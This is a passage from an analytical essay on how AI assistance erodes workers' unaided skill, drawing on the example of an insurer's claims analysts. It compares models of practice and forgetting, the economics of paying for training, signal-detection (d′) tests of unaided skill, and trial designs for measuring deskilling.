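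They also underestimate the lost productivity. They put it at about 20% on AI-free days, which is what the formula gives if s is 1.25. One such day a week would then reduce total output by 4%, or by 10% if s were 2. They treat one AI-free day in five as equivalent to doing 20% of tasks without AI, which is true only if AI doesn't speed up the work. If AI doubles output, one day in five covers just 11% of tasks.

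The model's link to real workers is weak. Park and colleagues estimated the rate of forgetting from a single before-and-after decline in each of several fields. For colonoscopy, they used the Polish study and assumed that the doctors worked with AI continuously, although those doctors did almost half their colonoscopies without it. The model fits changes in school mathematics scores across 15 countries well, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, but that isn't evidence about practice rules. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the model's tipping point is a hypothesis. On their scale, an AI model from April 2025 already had a capability of 0.96, so the practice results apply to AI weaker than today's.

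### Where the rising returns come from

If each hour of practice is more useful than the last, a few hours are nearly wasted, and an employer should require a lot of practice or none. If each hour is less useful than the last, the first few hours help the most. Which case holds depends mainly on whether learning requires existing skill.

A simplified calculation shows why. It assumes that people delegate everything except the required practice and that skill settles where learning balances forgetting. With Park and colleagues' baseline values (α = 0.05, β = 0.03), skill stays close to zero until people do about 37% of the work themselves. Below that level, they forget faster than they relearn, and relearning slows as their skill falls. Above it, skill rises steeply at first, then each extra 10% of practice adds less.

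The learning rule in *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (Krakauer, 2026) does not require people to have any skill to begin with. They learn in proportion to how much they practise and how far they are from the maximum. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) uses the same form but assumes that people learn and forget at the same rate, so someone who uses AI half the time ends up at half her potential.

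The table shows the long-run skill each rule produces, as a share of the maximum. The first two columns use the same rates of learning and forgetting, and all three assume that practice alone could restore full skill.

| Work done unassisted | Park and colleagues' rule | Krakauer's rule | Caosun and Aral's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
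| 40% | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

Returns rise at first under Park and colleagues' rule, fall under Krakauer's and stay constant under Caosun and Aral's. Krakauer's rule can also produce rising returns, but only if people forget faster than they learn. The full simulation gives higher values than those in the first column, probably because AI covers only about 70% of tasks in the simulation and people start out skilled.

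How much people learn from unassisted work plausibly depends partly on their existing skill. An analyst who no longer understands the policy's exclusions won't learn much from working through another file alone. A colleague who explains her mistakes could help her start learning again, but none of the three rules includes a teacher.

Krakauer's full model also has a tipping point, because people turn to the tool once their skill slips. Someone who never learned the task ends up dependent once the tool's availability passes about 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a well-trained person keeps her skill until availability reaches about 0.87. These numbers depend on the parameters Krakauer chose, but they support giving recruits more unassisted work than veterans. A fixed minimum of unassisted work would also weaken the feedback loop, because staff who lost skill couldn't delegate everything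 to the tool.

There is no good basis for a general figure such as 20%. The Polish and Yokohama studies don't show whether half is enough or more than necessary, and the reactor operators' quota may not suit other work. An employer could start with 10% of working time, which would limit lost output to a tenth. It could use that time for difficult cases and increase the share if people's skills decline.

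Some practice may not require switching AI off. Catrinescu describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand high-school students. Those with unrestricted AI did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without it. Others, whose version withheld solutions and prompted them to work things out, did 127% better in practice and no worse in the exam. Students on a single course differ greatly from claims analysts, but an assistant that asks questions instead of drafting might provide useful practice with less lost output than an AI-off day.

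### Why a firm would pay for skill it rarely needs

Singh and colleagues model a firm that decides, over two periods, how much to involve a worker in a task that AI does better. Involving her lowers output whenever the AI is working, but it builds the skill the firm needs from her when the AI fails.

Suppose a worker would complete 60% of tasks correctly without the AI, and practice would raise this to 70%. If the AI fails 5% of the time, the extra ten percentage points raise her average output by half a point. If it fails 1% of the time, they raise it by a tenth of a point. The firm compares this gain with the output it loses now to practice and the higher wage it will have to pay her later.

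The firm therefore aims for a target level of skill and doesn't pay to maintain skill above it. It gives the most unassisted work to the least-skilled workers, because they learn most from each hour and cost less to employ. In a claims team, the juniors would get the practice, and the firm would let the veterans' skill decline towards the target.

The target falls as the AI becomes more reliable, but the AI's capability doesn't affect it, because the worker's skill counts in the second period only when the AI is off. With the values in Singh and colleagues' main illustration, the firm stops paying for skill once it expects the AI to fail less than about 10% of the time. The illustration assumes a 35% failure rate in the second period. That is high for a tool that does most of the work, even though the model counts unusual cases the AI can't handle as failures, along with outages.

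A more reliable AI also makes skill harder to maintain. In the model, workers learn only if the AI sometimes fails and they have to step in. With the same illustrative rates of learning and forgetting, the firm has to keep a worker 57% engaged to hold her skill steady if the AI fails 45% of the time, and 98% engaged if it fails 1% of the time. Engagement includes reviewing, so these percentages aren't shares of time spent working unassisted. An AI-off drill could help because it lets workers experience a failure without waiting for a real one.

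The calculation counts ten small failures as equal to one large one. An insurer that could lose its biggest client after one terrible week should therefore pay for more skill than the average suggests. For the same reason, a better tool shouldn't reassure it too much, because Gan and Gan found that better checkers can leave weaker reserves.

Keeping people attentive costs money too. In *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, a Tuck School of Business podcast about a related model, Rob Shumsky explains that improving a moderately reliable AI can reduce profits, because workers become more tempted to pass on its output unchecked and the firm has to pay them more to stay alert. He adds that making skills easier to relearn can backfire, because people assume they can catch up later. An insurer that promises a refresher course to anyone who fails a drill might run into this problem.

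### When trained workers can leave

An analyst who can assess claims unaided is also useful to other insurers. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker argued that in a competitive market, firms won't pay for training in skills that workers can take elsewhere, so workers pay for it by accepting lower wages while they train.

Singh and colleagues added a second, identical firm to their model to see how competition affects AI-assisted work. Both firms pay the same wage for the same skill, so they compete for workers by how much the job teaches them. When workers care little about learning, Becker's argument holds, and firms involve them no more than a single firm would, and usually less.

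When workers care a lot about practice, a firm may offer more of it to attract them. It then concentrates the practice on people just below the AI's level, whose extra skill is worth the most in the labour market, rather than on the least skilled. In this case, a more capable AI increases workers' involvement because they can learn more from it. A more reliable AI can increase or decrease their involvement.

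It is unclear how many workers would choose an employer because it offers unassisted work. Many of METR's developers avoided working without AI even when METR paid them. A junior analyst who worries about her career might feel differently, especially if other employers tested her unaided skill before hiring her.

One firm can also leave the training to the other. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, the firm that trains nobody earns 7.732 per worker and the firm that trains earns 7.465, about 3% less, because trained workers later move between them. The AI in this example fails 72% of the time in the first period and 48% in the second, so the example shows that free-riding can be profitable, but not that it would be profitable with a reliable tool.

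An insurer can limit this risk by concentrating on knowledge that is useful mainly in-house, such as how its older policies treat empty houses. That knowledge alone wouldn't produce a complete analyst, though, and a recruit needs the general skill first.

### Clients, delays and the AI bill

These models measure lost output but not the difference between a delayed file and a wrong decision. Suppose the insurer's analysts handle 50 files a week without AI and make serious mistakes in 6% of them, compared with 3% when they use AI. The practice would then cause about 78 extra serious mistakes a year. Clients whose files are handled without AI also wait longer.

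The insurer could prevent many of these mistakes by having the AI assess the file after the analyst commits to a decision but before the letter goes out. This is harder in a colonoscopy, where the doctor can't look again once the patient has gone home. The detection rate in Yokohama was lower without AI, so a hospital should know how many adenomas its doctors miss before it schedules AI-free sessions.

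Practising on finished cases avoids any risk to clients, but it reduces output more than practising on live ones. If staff spend a fraction f of their time working without AI, and AI makes them s times as fast, practice on live cases reduces output by f(1 − 1/s), while practice on finished cases reduces it by f. The difference is f/s. When f is 10%, that is 5% of output if s is 2 but only 1% if s is 10. The case for practising on live clients therefore weakens as AI gets faster, unless the work depends on a patient in the room or on real time pressure.

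Switching AI off saves little where the employer pays per user. Catrinescu puts an AI licence at €600 a year and a senior employee's salary at €85,000, or about €110,000 with the employer's other costs. Using the AI a tenth less would save at most €60, or nothing if the fee is flat, while a 5% loss of output would waste about €5,500 of paid time. Agents billed by use can cost far more, as Uber found. But switching them off saves more than the lost output is worth only if the AI costs more than the value of the extra work it produces, and such an employer should use less AI anyway.

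Not practising also has costs. According to UQ Business School's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (2024), the company whose accountants had forgotten fixed-asset accounting learned of the problem when a client found errors in their reports, and it then had to pay the software provider to fix them.

### Who should pay

Even within a company, the person who decides how much a worker uses AI may not be the one who loses skill. Caosun and Aral compare a manager who plans three years ahead with a worker who plans ten. With their illustrative numbers, the manager has the worker use AI for 26% of her time, and her skill settles at 75% of its potential. If the worker chose, she would use AI for 14% of her time, and her skill would settle at 86%. Caosun and Aral suggest basing part of a manager's bonus on how the skills of the people they supervised develop later.

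Catrinescu models how long the benefit can take to arrive. In one scenario, a firm gives juniors a fifth of the work that AI can't yet do well and has them do it unaided. The firm loses about 4% of its work in 2035, compared with 1.5% if it doesn't do this. By 2050 it loses less with the practice (4.7%) than without it (9.1%), because saving money on juniors would have left it short of senior staff. Several inputs are guesses, so the dates are unreliable, but few managers would accept a loss now for a benefit that arrives after they leave.

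Workers already bear much of the cost of their training, which weakens the case for making them pay for unassisted practice because they keep the skill. Catrinescu estimates that an expert's training costs €433,000 and that the expert bears 93% of it, mostly through lost earnings and unpaid study, though that share depends heavily on assuming five hours of private study a week for 20 years. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's experts get so much from AI partly because they went through training that AI now lets others avoid. Juniors may reasonably skip unassisted hours if they have to accept lower pay for them while colleagues elsewhere produce more with AI.

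When clients would suffer from the loss of a skill, the employer should pay for the unassisted practice that maintains it, and a regulator may have to require this. A policyholder whose claim an analyst wrongly refuses may never learn of the mistake, so the insurer has little financial reason to prevent it, whereas a company client with its own accountants can find errors and complain. If a regulator holds every insurer to the same standard, none can undercut the others by neglecting it. Customers will probably pay through slightly higher premiums, which seems fair because the skill protects them.

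When a firm stops training, other employers suffer too, because there are fewer skilled people to hire. Caosun and Aral point out that no single firm has an incentive to prevent an economy-wide loss of expertise. An industry could charge every employer a levy and pay the money to those that train. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), which is about a different harm from automation, argues that a policy can't correct a harm unless it acts on the cause. If the levy paid for AI-free hours, firms might just fill those hours with easy work. Paying for each recruit who could assess difficult claims unaided would be closer to what the industry needs, even if the recruit then took a job with a competitor.

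## Testing whether unaided skill has been kept

An industry that pays employers for each capable recruit needs a test of who is capable. An insurer that has set a minimum of unassisted work also needs one, to check whether the minimum is high enough. Gan and Gan describe the most complete method so far, based on signal detection theory, which psychologists use to measure how well people pick out a faint signal from noise. Nobody seems to have tried the whole method in a workplace, and a small organization would find parts of it difficult.

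### Hits, false alarms and d′

To test an analyst, the insurer turns off the AI and gives her 200 finished assessments, 100 with a known error and 100 without. She flags the ones she thinks are wrong. Her hit rate is the share of faulty assessments she flags, and her false-alarm rate is the share of sound ones she flags. The insurer needs both rates, because an analyst who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%.

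The sensitivity index, d′ ("d-prime"), combines the two rates into one measure of how well she tells faulty assessments from sound ones. It is based on the assumption that every assessment raises some degree of suspicion in her, and that faulty ones raise more on average. If suspicion follows a bell curve for each type, and the two curves are equally wide, d′ is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. An analyst who can't tell the two types apart has a d′ of zero.

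Nobody can observe suspicion directly, but the two rates reveal the distance. She flags everything above some threshold. If she flags 5% of the sound assessments, the threshold must be 1.645 standard deviations above their average, because 5% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. If she flags half of the faulty ones, the threshold must be exactly at their average. The two averages are therefore 1.645 apart. The general formula is:

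d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(5%) is −1.645 and z(90%) is 1.282. To catch 90% of errors at the same false-alarm rate, she would need a d′ of 2.926.

Using d′ avoids the common mistake of comparing people only by how many errors they catch. An analyst who catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 30% of correct items has a d′ of 1.37. A colleague who catches 60% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct items has a d′ of 1.90. The colleague is better at telling good work from bad, and the first analyst catches more errors only because she flags more of everything.

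In Gan and Gan's example, catching 90% of errors takes about 3.4 times as much task-specific skill as catching half of them. They measure skill by the square of d′, because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. People with no training in the task have a d′² of 0.25, so Gan and Gan subtract that amount to find what the training contributes. That leaves a task-specific skill of 2.46 (1.645² − 0.25) for catching half the errors and 8.31 (2.926² − 0.25) for catching 90%.

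The formula can mislead if the two bell curves differ in width. To check, the insurer can ask analysts to rate their suspicion of each file from 1 to 5 instead of just flagging files. The ratings show how hits and false alarms change together as the threshold moves. If the widths differ, Gan and Gan recommend a different index.

### Separating the tool's contribution from the people's

The same scale shows how much of a team's performance comes from its AI. In Gan and Gan's example, people catch 50% of errors alone and 91.1% with an automated checker, with 5% false alarms in both cases. Their d′² rises from 2.71 to 8.96, so the checker contributes 6.25 and the people contribute 2.71, of which anyone could supply 0.25.

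The insurer should also score the checker alone on the same files. If the checker's d′² is 6.25, a team that combined the checker's evidence perfectly with its own would catch the full 91.1%. If the team catches only 80%, its d′² is about 6.2, so the checker has added only about 3.5 and more than 40% of its potential contribution is lost. The analysts may be deferring to the checker when they know better, which is automation bias. They may also be noticing the same errors as the checker, or the checker may report only a pass or fail and not how confident it is. The calculation can't distinguish these causes, though a drill with planted errors could help.

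Repeating the checker's own test on fresh files can also alert the insurer to a failure while the software still seems to work. The checker's score might fall, for example, because the insurer has started selling a type of policy that the checker handles badly.

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes a similar protocol for people who check factual claims with AI. Trattner calls the gap between assisted and unassisted scores the "tool-removal cost" but warns that, despite the name, it measures only how much the tool helps at the moment. The gap grows when the tool improves, even if the people haven't changed, so managers may misread a big gap as deskilling.

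Trattner would assess the tool's effect on people by comparing their later unaided results with those of people who practised differently. In an invented example, people who practised with AI later judge 70% of new claims correctly without it, as do people who practised by hand, while people who didn't practise get 60%. The AI group scores 20 points higher with the tool on. It relies on the tool for those points, but it has learned as much as the group that practised by hand.

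### How many cases a test needs

Gan and Gan estimate that d′ has a standard error of about 0.25 on a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, so the true value usually lies within about 0.5 of the measured one. An analyst who scores 1.645 could have a true d′ anywhere from about 1.16 to 2.13. At a 5% false-alarm rate, she could be catching between 31% and 69% of errors.

A test of this size is far too coarse to show a gradual decline. In Gan and Gan's model, people who get no practice or training lose 15% of their task-specific skill per period. The first period's loss lowers d′ from 1.645 to about 1.53, and the share of errors caught from 50% to about 45%. But the difference in d′ between two tests of this size has a standard error of about 0.35, three times the fall the insurer is trying to detect. Each test would need about 36 times as many cases for the fall to be twice the standard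 error.

The easiest way to improve the estimate is to add error-free files. With 400 of them instead of 100, the standard error drops to 0.16. An analyst with a 5% false-alarm rate flags only about five of 100 error-free files, so a chance difference of two or three changes the estimate a lot. These files don't need invented errors, though someone still has to confirm that they contain none.

The insurer's eight analysts might hold a quarterly drill in which each checks ten assessments without AI, five faulty and five sound. Their pooled d′ would have a standard error of about 0.39, so only a fall of about 1.1 from one quarter to the next would clearly stand out from chance. The team could therefore go from catching half of all errors to catching 14%, barely more than the 12.6% that untrained people catch in the model, before the drill reliably showed a decline.

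The drill is too small to score individuals. An analyst with a 5% false-alarm rate has about a three-in-four chance of flagging none of her five sound files, and the formula gives no finite answer for a rate of zero. Standard corrections fix this, but they don't make five files informative. Riva and colleagues advise organizations to use tests of unassisted competence to monitor the organization, not to screen individuals, which seems right for a drill of this size.

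A small drill still gives people practice and can expose specific gaps. If three analysts miss the same exclusion, the manager knows what to teach next. But the manager shouldn't tell the board that skills are intact just because the score hasn't changed significantly.

One large test a year would suit this team better. If a period in the model is a quarter, a year without practice would cut the share of errors caught from 50% to 34%. With 300 faulty and 300 sound files in each annual test, or 75 files per analyst, a fall of that size would be about twice the standard error. These figures also assume that every file is different. If all eight analysts check the same ten files, the insurer mostly learns how they handle those ten. Several insurers with similar policies could share the cost of preparing a large set.

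### Estimating how fast skill fades

With repeated tests, an organization can estimate its own rate of skill loss instead of borrowing one from studies of other work. Gan and Gan describe the change from one period to the next like this:

next skill = q × current skill + what practice and training add

Skill here means unaided d′² minus the untrained baseline, and q is the share of skill kept each period. The simplest case is a team that does almost no unassisted work between two tests. If its skill falls from 2.46 to 1.28 over four quarters, it has kept 52%. The quarterly q is the fourth root of 0.52, or about 0.85, so the team is losing about 15% of its remaining skill each quarter.

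Most teams will have done varying amounts of practice. With enough people and tests, the organization can use a regression to predict each score from the previous score and the practice and training recorded in between. The regression estimates how much skill people keep without practice or training and how much an hour of each activity adds.

Noisy scores make skill seem to fade faster than it does, because of regression to the mean. To correct for this, Gan and Gan suggest splitting each test in half and using the score on one half as an instrumental variable to remove the effect of chance from the other.

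The two tests also have to be equally hard. Trattner points out that a drop in scores from one set of cases to another isn't evidence of skill loss if nobody has compared their difficulty. The insurer could prepare two sets of cases, A and B, and have half the analysts take A first and the other half take B first.

These estimates would give a minimum-practice rule a better basis than a round number of hours. To hold skill steady at 2.46 when 15% is lost each quarter, practice and training have to add 0.37 a quarter. If the regression showed that an hour of unassisted work added 0.01, an invented figure, each analyst would need 37 hours a quarter, or about 7% of her time. No organization seems to have published a real figure. Gan and Gan suggest combining minimum practice, a periodic unaided test and a supervised return for people who fall behind, as the reactor rules do, but setting the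 minimum by the share of errors that people must catch.

### The reserve when the AI fails

A simulation by Gan and Gan shows how much a better tool can shrink an organization's reserve, the unaided skill it has when its AI fails. The simulated organization chooses how much practice and training to pay for, and it bears the full cost of any errors it misses. The table shows three versions of the organization after the checker has worked for a long time.

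| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | After 5 periods without it | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organization with the strongest checker keeps no routine practice. When the checker fails, however, the organization starts rebuilding at once and closes most of the gap within ten periods, so most of the damage occurs early.

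The organization is acting reasonably unless errors during a failure could ruin it. Averaged over a long history, it misses 8.8% of errors with the strongest checker and 15.0% with the weakest. During failures, it misses 41.3% with the strongest and 23.0% with the weakest. In the simulation, ensuring that people could always catch at least half of all errors without the strongest checker would raise the organization's costs by about 15%.

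All these numbers depend on values that Gan and Gan chose for illustration. Their checker is unavailable 20% of the time, which is high for ordinary outages, but that figure could also represent work the checker can't handle.

Retraining takes time to work, so the reserve of skill has to last until then. In Gan and Gan's earlier example, an organization that loses 10% of its skill per period and waits four periods for new training to take effect has to start with 1.372 times the skill it needs.

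If the insurer's analysts must catch at least half of all errors throughout that time, they need to be able to catch about 60% when the AI fails. Training already under way lowers this requirement, as does anything people relearn by working by hand during the outage. Resignations raise it because they remove skill from the team, as forgetting does.

An AI service's average uptime is a poor guide to how much unaided skill a team needs in reserve, because it doesn't show how long each outage lasts. A service that is down for half an hour every day and one that is down for one week a year are both unavailable about 2% of the time. Analysts can wait out a half-hour outage, but they need to be able to work without the AI during a week-long one.

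The insurer also has alternatives to keeping a large reserve. Analysts could flag files more readily during an outage. If they accepted 20% false alarms instead of 5%, the organization with the strongest checker would catch 50.6% of errors at the first failure instead of 21.5%. If 380 of the week's 400 files were sound, the team would hold back about 76 sound files for a second look instead of 19. The insurer could also postpone claims that can safely wait a week, perhaps one for a dented car door, and limit its reserve to urgent claims, such as one for replacing a flooded boiler in winter.

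### What AI-free contests reveal and whom they miss

Competitive programming has had AI-free assessments throughout the spread of AI coding tools. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Users could practise with as much AI as they liked. Yao linked some of them to the rosters of two international contests whose finals are held in person, supervised and without AI.

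Yao couldn't see who used AI, so he or she inferred it from practice records. A programmer who submits AI-written code should solve more problems at the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem and make fewer quick corrections after a failure. Among 5,283 users who didn't appear on the contest rosters, those whose practice fit this pattern more closely improved less. Each standard deviation increase in the pattern was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, a difference equal to 6% of the average gain. Among 1,407 users on the rosters, there was no clear relationship.

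At the university contest finals, competitors who had started in the AI era did slightly better if their practice had shifted towards the pattern. Each additional standard deviation of shift was associated with their team solving about 0.16 more problems, compared with an average of 4.8. This result comes from only 67 people.

In Yao's explanation, learners with the same practice record can be of two kinds, those who let the AI do the work and those who use it to get more out of practice. Both look good while the AI is on, but the learners who pass the AI-free qualifying rounds are mostly of the second kind.

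The evidence for that explanation is weak, though the explanation is plausible. The practice pattern did not change sharply when the main AI tools came out, and the difference between newer and older users was largest on hard problems, where AI was probably least able to supply a correct first attempt, so the pattern may partly reflect something else. People on the rosters were also more likely to drop out of the analysis (43.3% versus 33.5% of the others), and in the worst case this difference in dropout could explain nearly all of the difference between the two groups.

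The study is more useful as a warning about who takes the test, because an AI-free contest measures only the skill of those who qualified. An insurer that tests only volunteers, or only analysts who have met the practice minimum, could find excellent unaided skill while the rest of the team gets worse. It should test everyone or a random sample, including people who haven't worked without AI for months.

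Yao also notes that an AI-free assessment can reveal who has a skill without building it in anyone. An announced assessment might encourage people to practise, which an employer may want, but the contest data can't show whether it does. If analysts practise for two weeks before an announced test, their scores will show what they can do after practising, whereas an outage comes without notice. A few unannounced test files during the year would better show how they would perform in an outage.

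### A trial of AI adoption

Gan and Gan propose a stepped-wedge trial to test whether AI tools cause people to lose skill. Every team eventually gets the tool, in random order. For example, an insurer with twelve claims teams could introduce its AI to three more teams each quarter. All twelve would take an unaided test before the first introduction and again every quarter, and the insurer would record how much practice, training and unassisted work each team did.

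Until the last teams get the tool, some teams have it and others don't, but all face the same season, policies and workload. A change that affects everybody therefore won't look like an effect of the AI. The Polish colonoscopy study had no such comparison. Gan and Gan would also give extra training to randomly chosen teams, to test whether it can replace the practice the tool takes away. If skill stayed stable despite less practice, or cheap training was enough to maintain it, there would be much less reason to worry.

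The design is poorly suited to measuring slow changes. Once the last three teams get the tool, no team is left to compare with, so this insurer could measure the effects of at most nine months' use. The design also comes too late for the many organizations that have already adopted AI.

### A trial of different unassisted shares

Those organizations could randomly assign people to different amounts of unassisted work. An insurer, or several together, might have one group use AI all the time and others work without it for 10%, 20% or 40% of their hours. Someone other than the analyst should choose the unassisted files. After a year, everyone would take the same kind of unaided test on new files.

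Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, and people who hadn't asked solved 3.86. Weaker solvers may have asked for help more often, which could explain the gap.

Using four groups would also help show whether small amounts of practice are nearly wasted, as Park and colleagues' learning rule implies, or help the most, as Krakauer's implies.

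The test shouldn't take place on the day people lose their AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants had AI for the first 12 problems and then continued without it. They solved fewer of the remaining problems and skipped more than people who had never had AI. Someone who skips a problem may know how to solve it but resent doing so by hand. The size of the effect is uncertain because more people seem to have dropped out of the group without AI. An insurer should count skipped files separately from wrong answers and give people some time to readjust before testing them.

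An immediate test can also miss harm. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no sign that using AI hurt people's performance after the researchers took it away. But the follow-up came straight after the main task and did not give participants a new task requiring the same skills, so it provides no evidence about lasting skill. Trattner suggests waiting 7 to 14 days before testing, with later tests if people use the tool for months or years.

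Dropouts are likely to be a problem. METR's developers held back tasks to avoid doing them by hand, and analysts in the 40% group will have the most reason to leave or quietly use a chatbot. The insurer should count everyone in their randomly assigned group, including people who did less unassisted work than planned, and report how many left each group. Otherwise it could compare all of the 10% group with only the keenest members of the 40% group.

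Similar scores in the 10% and 40% groups wouldn't be enough to show that 10% is sufficient. Trattner warns that the lack of a significant difference doesn't establish that two groups are equal. The insurer has to decide beforehand how large a difference it would ignore, say five percentage points in errors caught. If the confidence interval then runs from 9 points worse to 7 points better, the question is still open, because the true difference could be more than five points.

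A trial like this has to be large. Suppose analysts' true d′ varies with a standard deviation of 0.4, which is a guess, and each analyst takes a test of 50 faulty and 50 sound files. Each group then needs about 110 people to give an 80% chance of detecting a d′ difference of 0.2 between two groups, which is roughly the difference between catching 50% and 42% of errors. If a fifth of participants leave, the insurer would have to recruit about 550 people for the four groups.

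At 20 minutes a file, the test would take each person most of a working week. Halving its length would raise the number of people needed per group to only about 160, which is probably a good trade. Testing people at the start as well would reduce the number needed, because it would show how good each person already was. Assigning whole teams instead of individuals would increase the number, but may be necessary if colleagues on the same team help each other. A large insurer or an industry body could run such a trial, but a team of eight will have to rely on other people's results.

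### Reports with no single right answer

These tests require cases that are clearly faulty or sound. A market analyst's report or a lawyer's draft can be good in several ways, so a hit rate makes little sense for such work, and blind scoring can replace it.

The trial with 133 patent lawyers, whose results Riva and colleagues summarize, shows how such a test can work. Under its registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), two expert raters who don't know which lawyers had AI independently score each draft from 1 to 5 on legal strength, technical accuracy, strategic ambiguity, completeness and clarity. Every lawyer works from the same inventor's notes and figures for at most four hours, and repeats the exercise with new material three months later. The lawyers also critique and correct two sample drafts, which tests their judgement separately from their writing.

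AI raised the quality of drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*. Only 91 lawyers completed the whole experiment. Everyone did the final correction task without AI. On that task, senior lawyers who had previously used AI scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than senior lawyers who had not, according to a Korean summary, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). Juniors who had used AI scored no higher on average than those who had not, but their scores were more spread out.

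David Autor, the economist who led the trial, told Fortune that young professionals should "beware of the illusion of competence" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*). The advice is sensible, but the trial's result for juniors is compatible with a large gain or a large loss. Only 24 juniors did the unaided task, seven of them in the group without AI, so the average effect on juniors could easily be 0.9 standard deviations higher or lower than the trial found.

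An insurer could score its analysts' written assessments in a similar way. Analysts would write them without AI, and someone would remove names, dates and anything else that reveals the author. Two raters would score all the assessments in random order at the end of the study, so that a gradual change in their standards isn't mistaken for a change in skill. If Cohen's kappa shows that the raters often disagree, the insurer would need clearer criteria before drawing conclusions.

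Written work is easier to test than error detection in one respect, because a team that never tested its unaided skill before adopting AI still has the reports that people wrote by hand. The insurer can pair an old report with a new unaided one on a similar claim and ask raters which is better. If quality hasn't changed, raters should prefer the old report about half the time. If they prefer it in 64% of the pairs, quality has fallen by about half a standard deviation, assuming that quality follows a bell curve. About 50 pairs are enough for a fall of that size to show up as roughly twice the standard error, so each of the eight analysts would have to write only six or seven new reports.

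Old reports are an imperfect baseline because the insurer may have kept only the good ones, the claims may have become harder, and some of the best writers may have left. Raters might also recognize an old report by its template, so the organizer should put old and new reports into the same format. It would help to include a few claims with a known trap, such as two medical records that contradict each other, because a fluent report can earn high marks for clarity while missing the fact that should have decided the claim.
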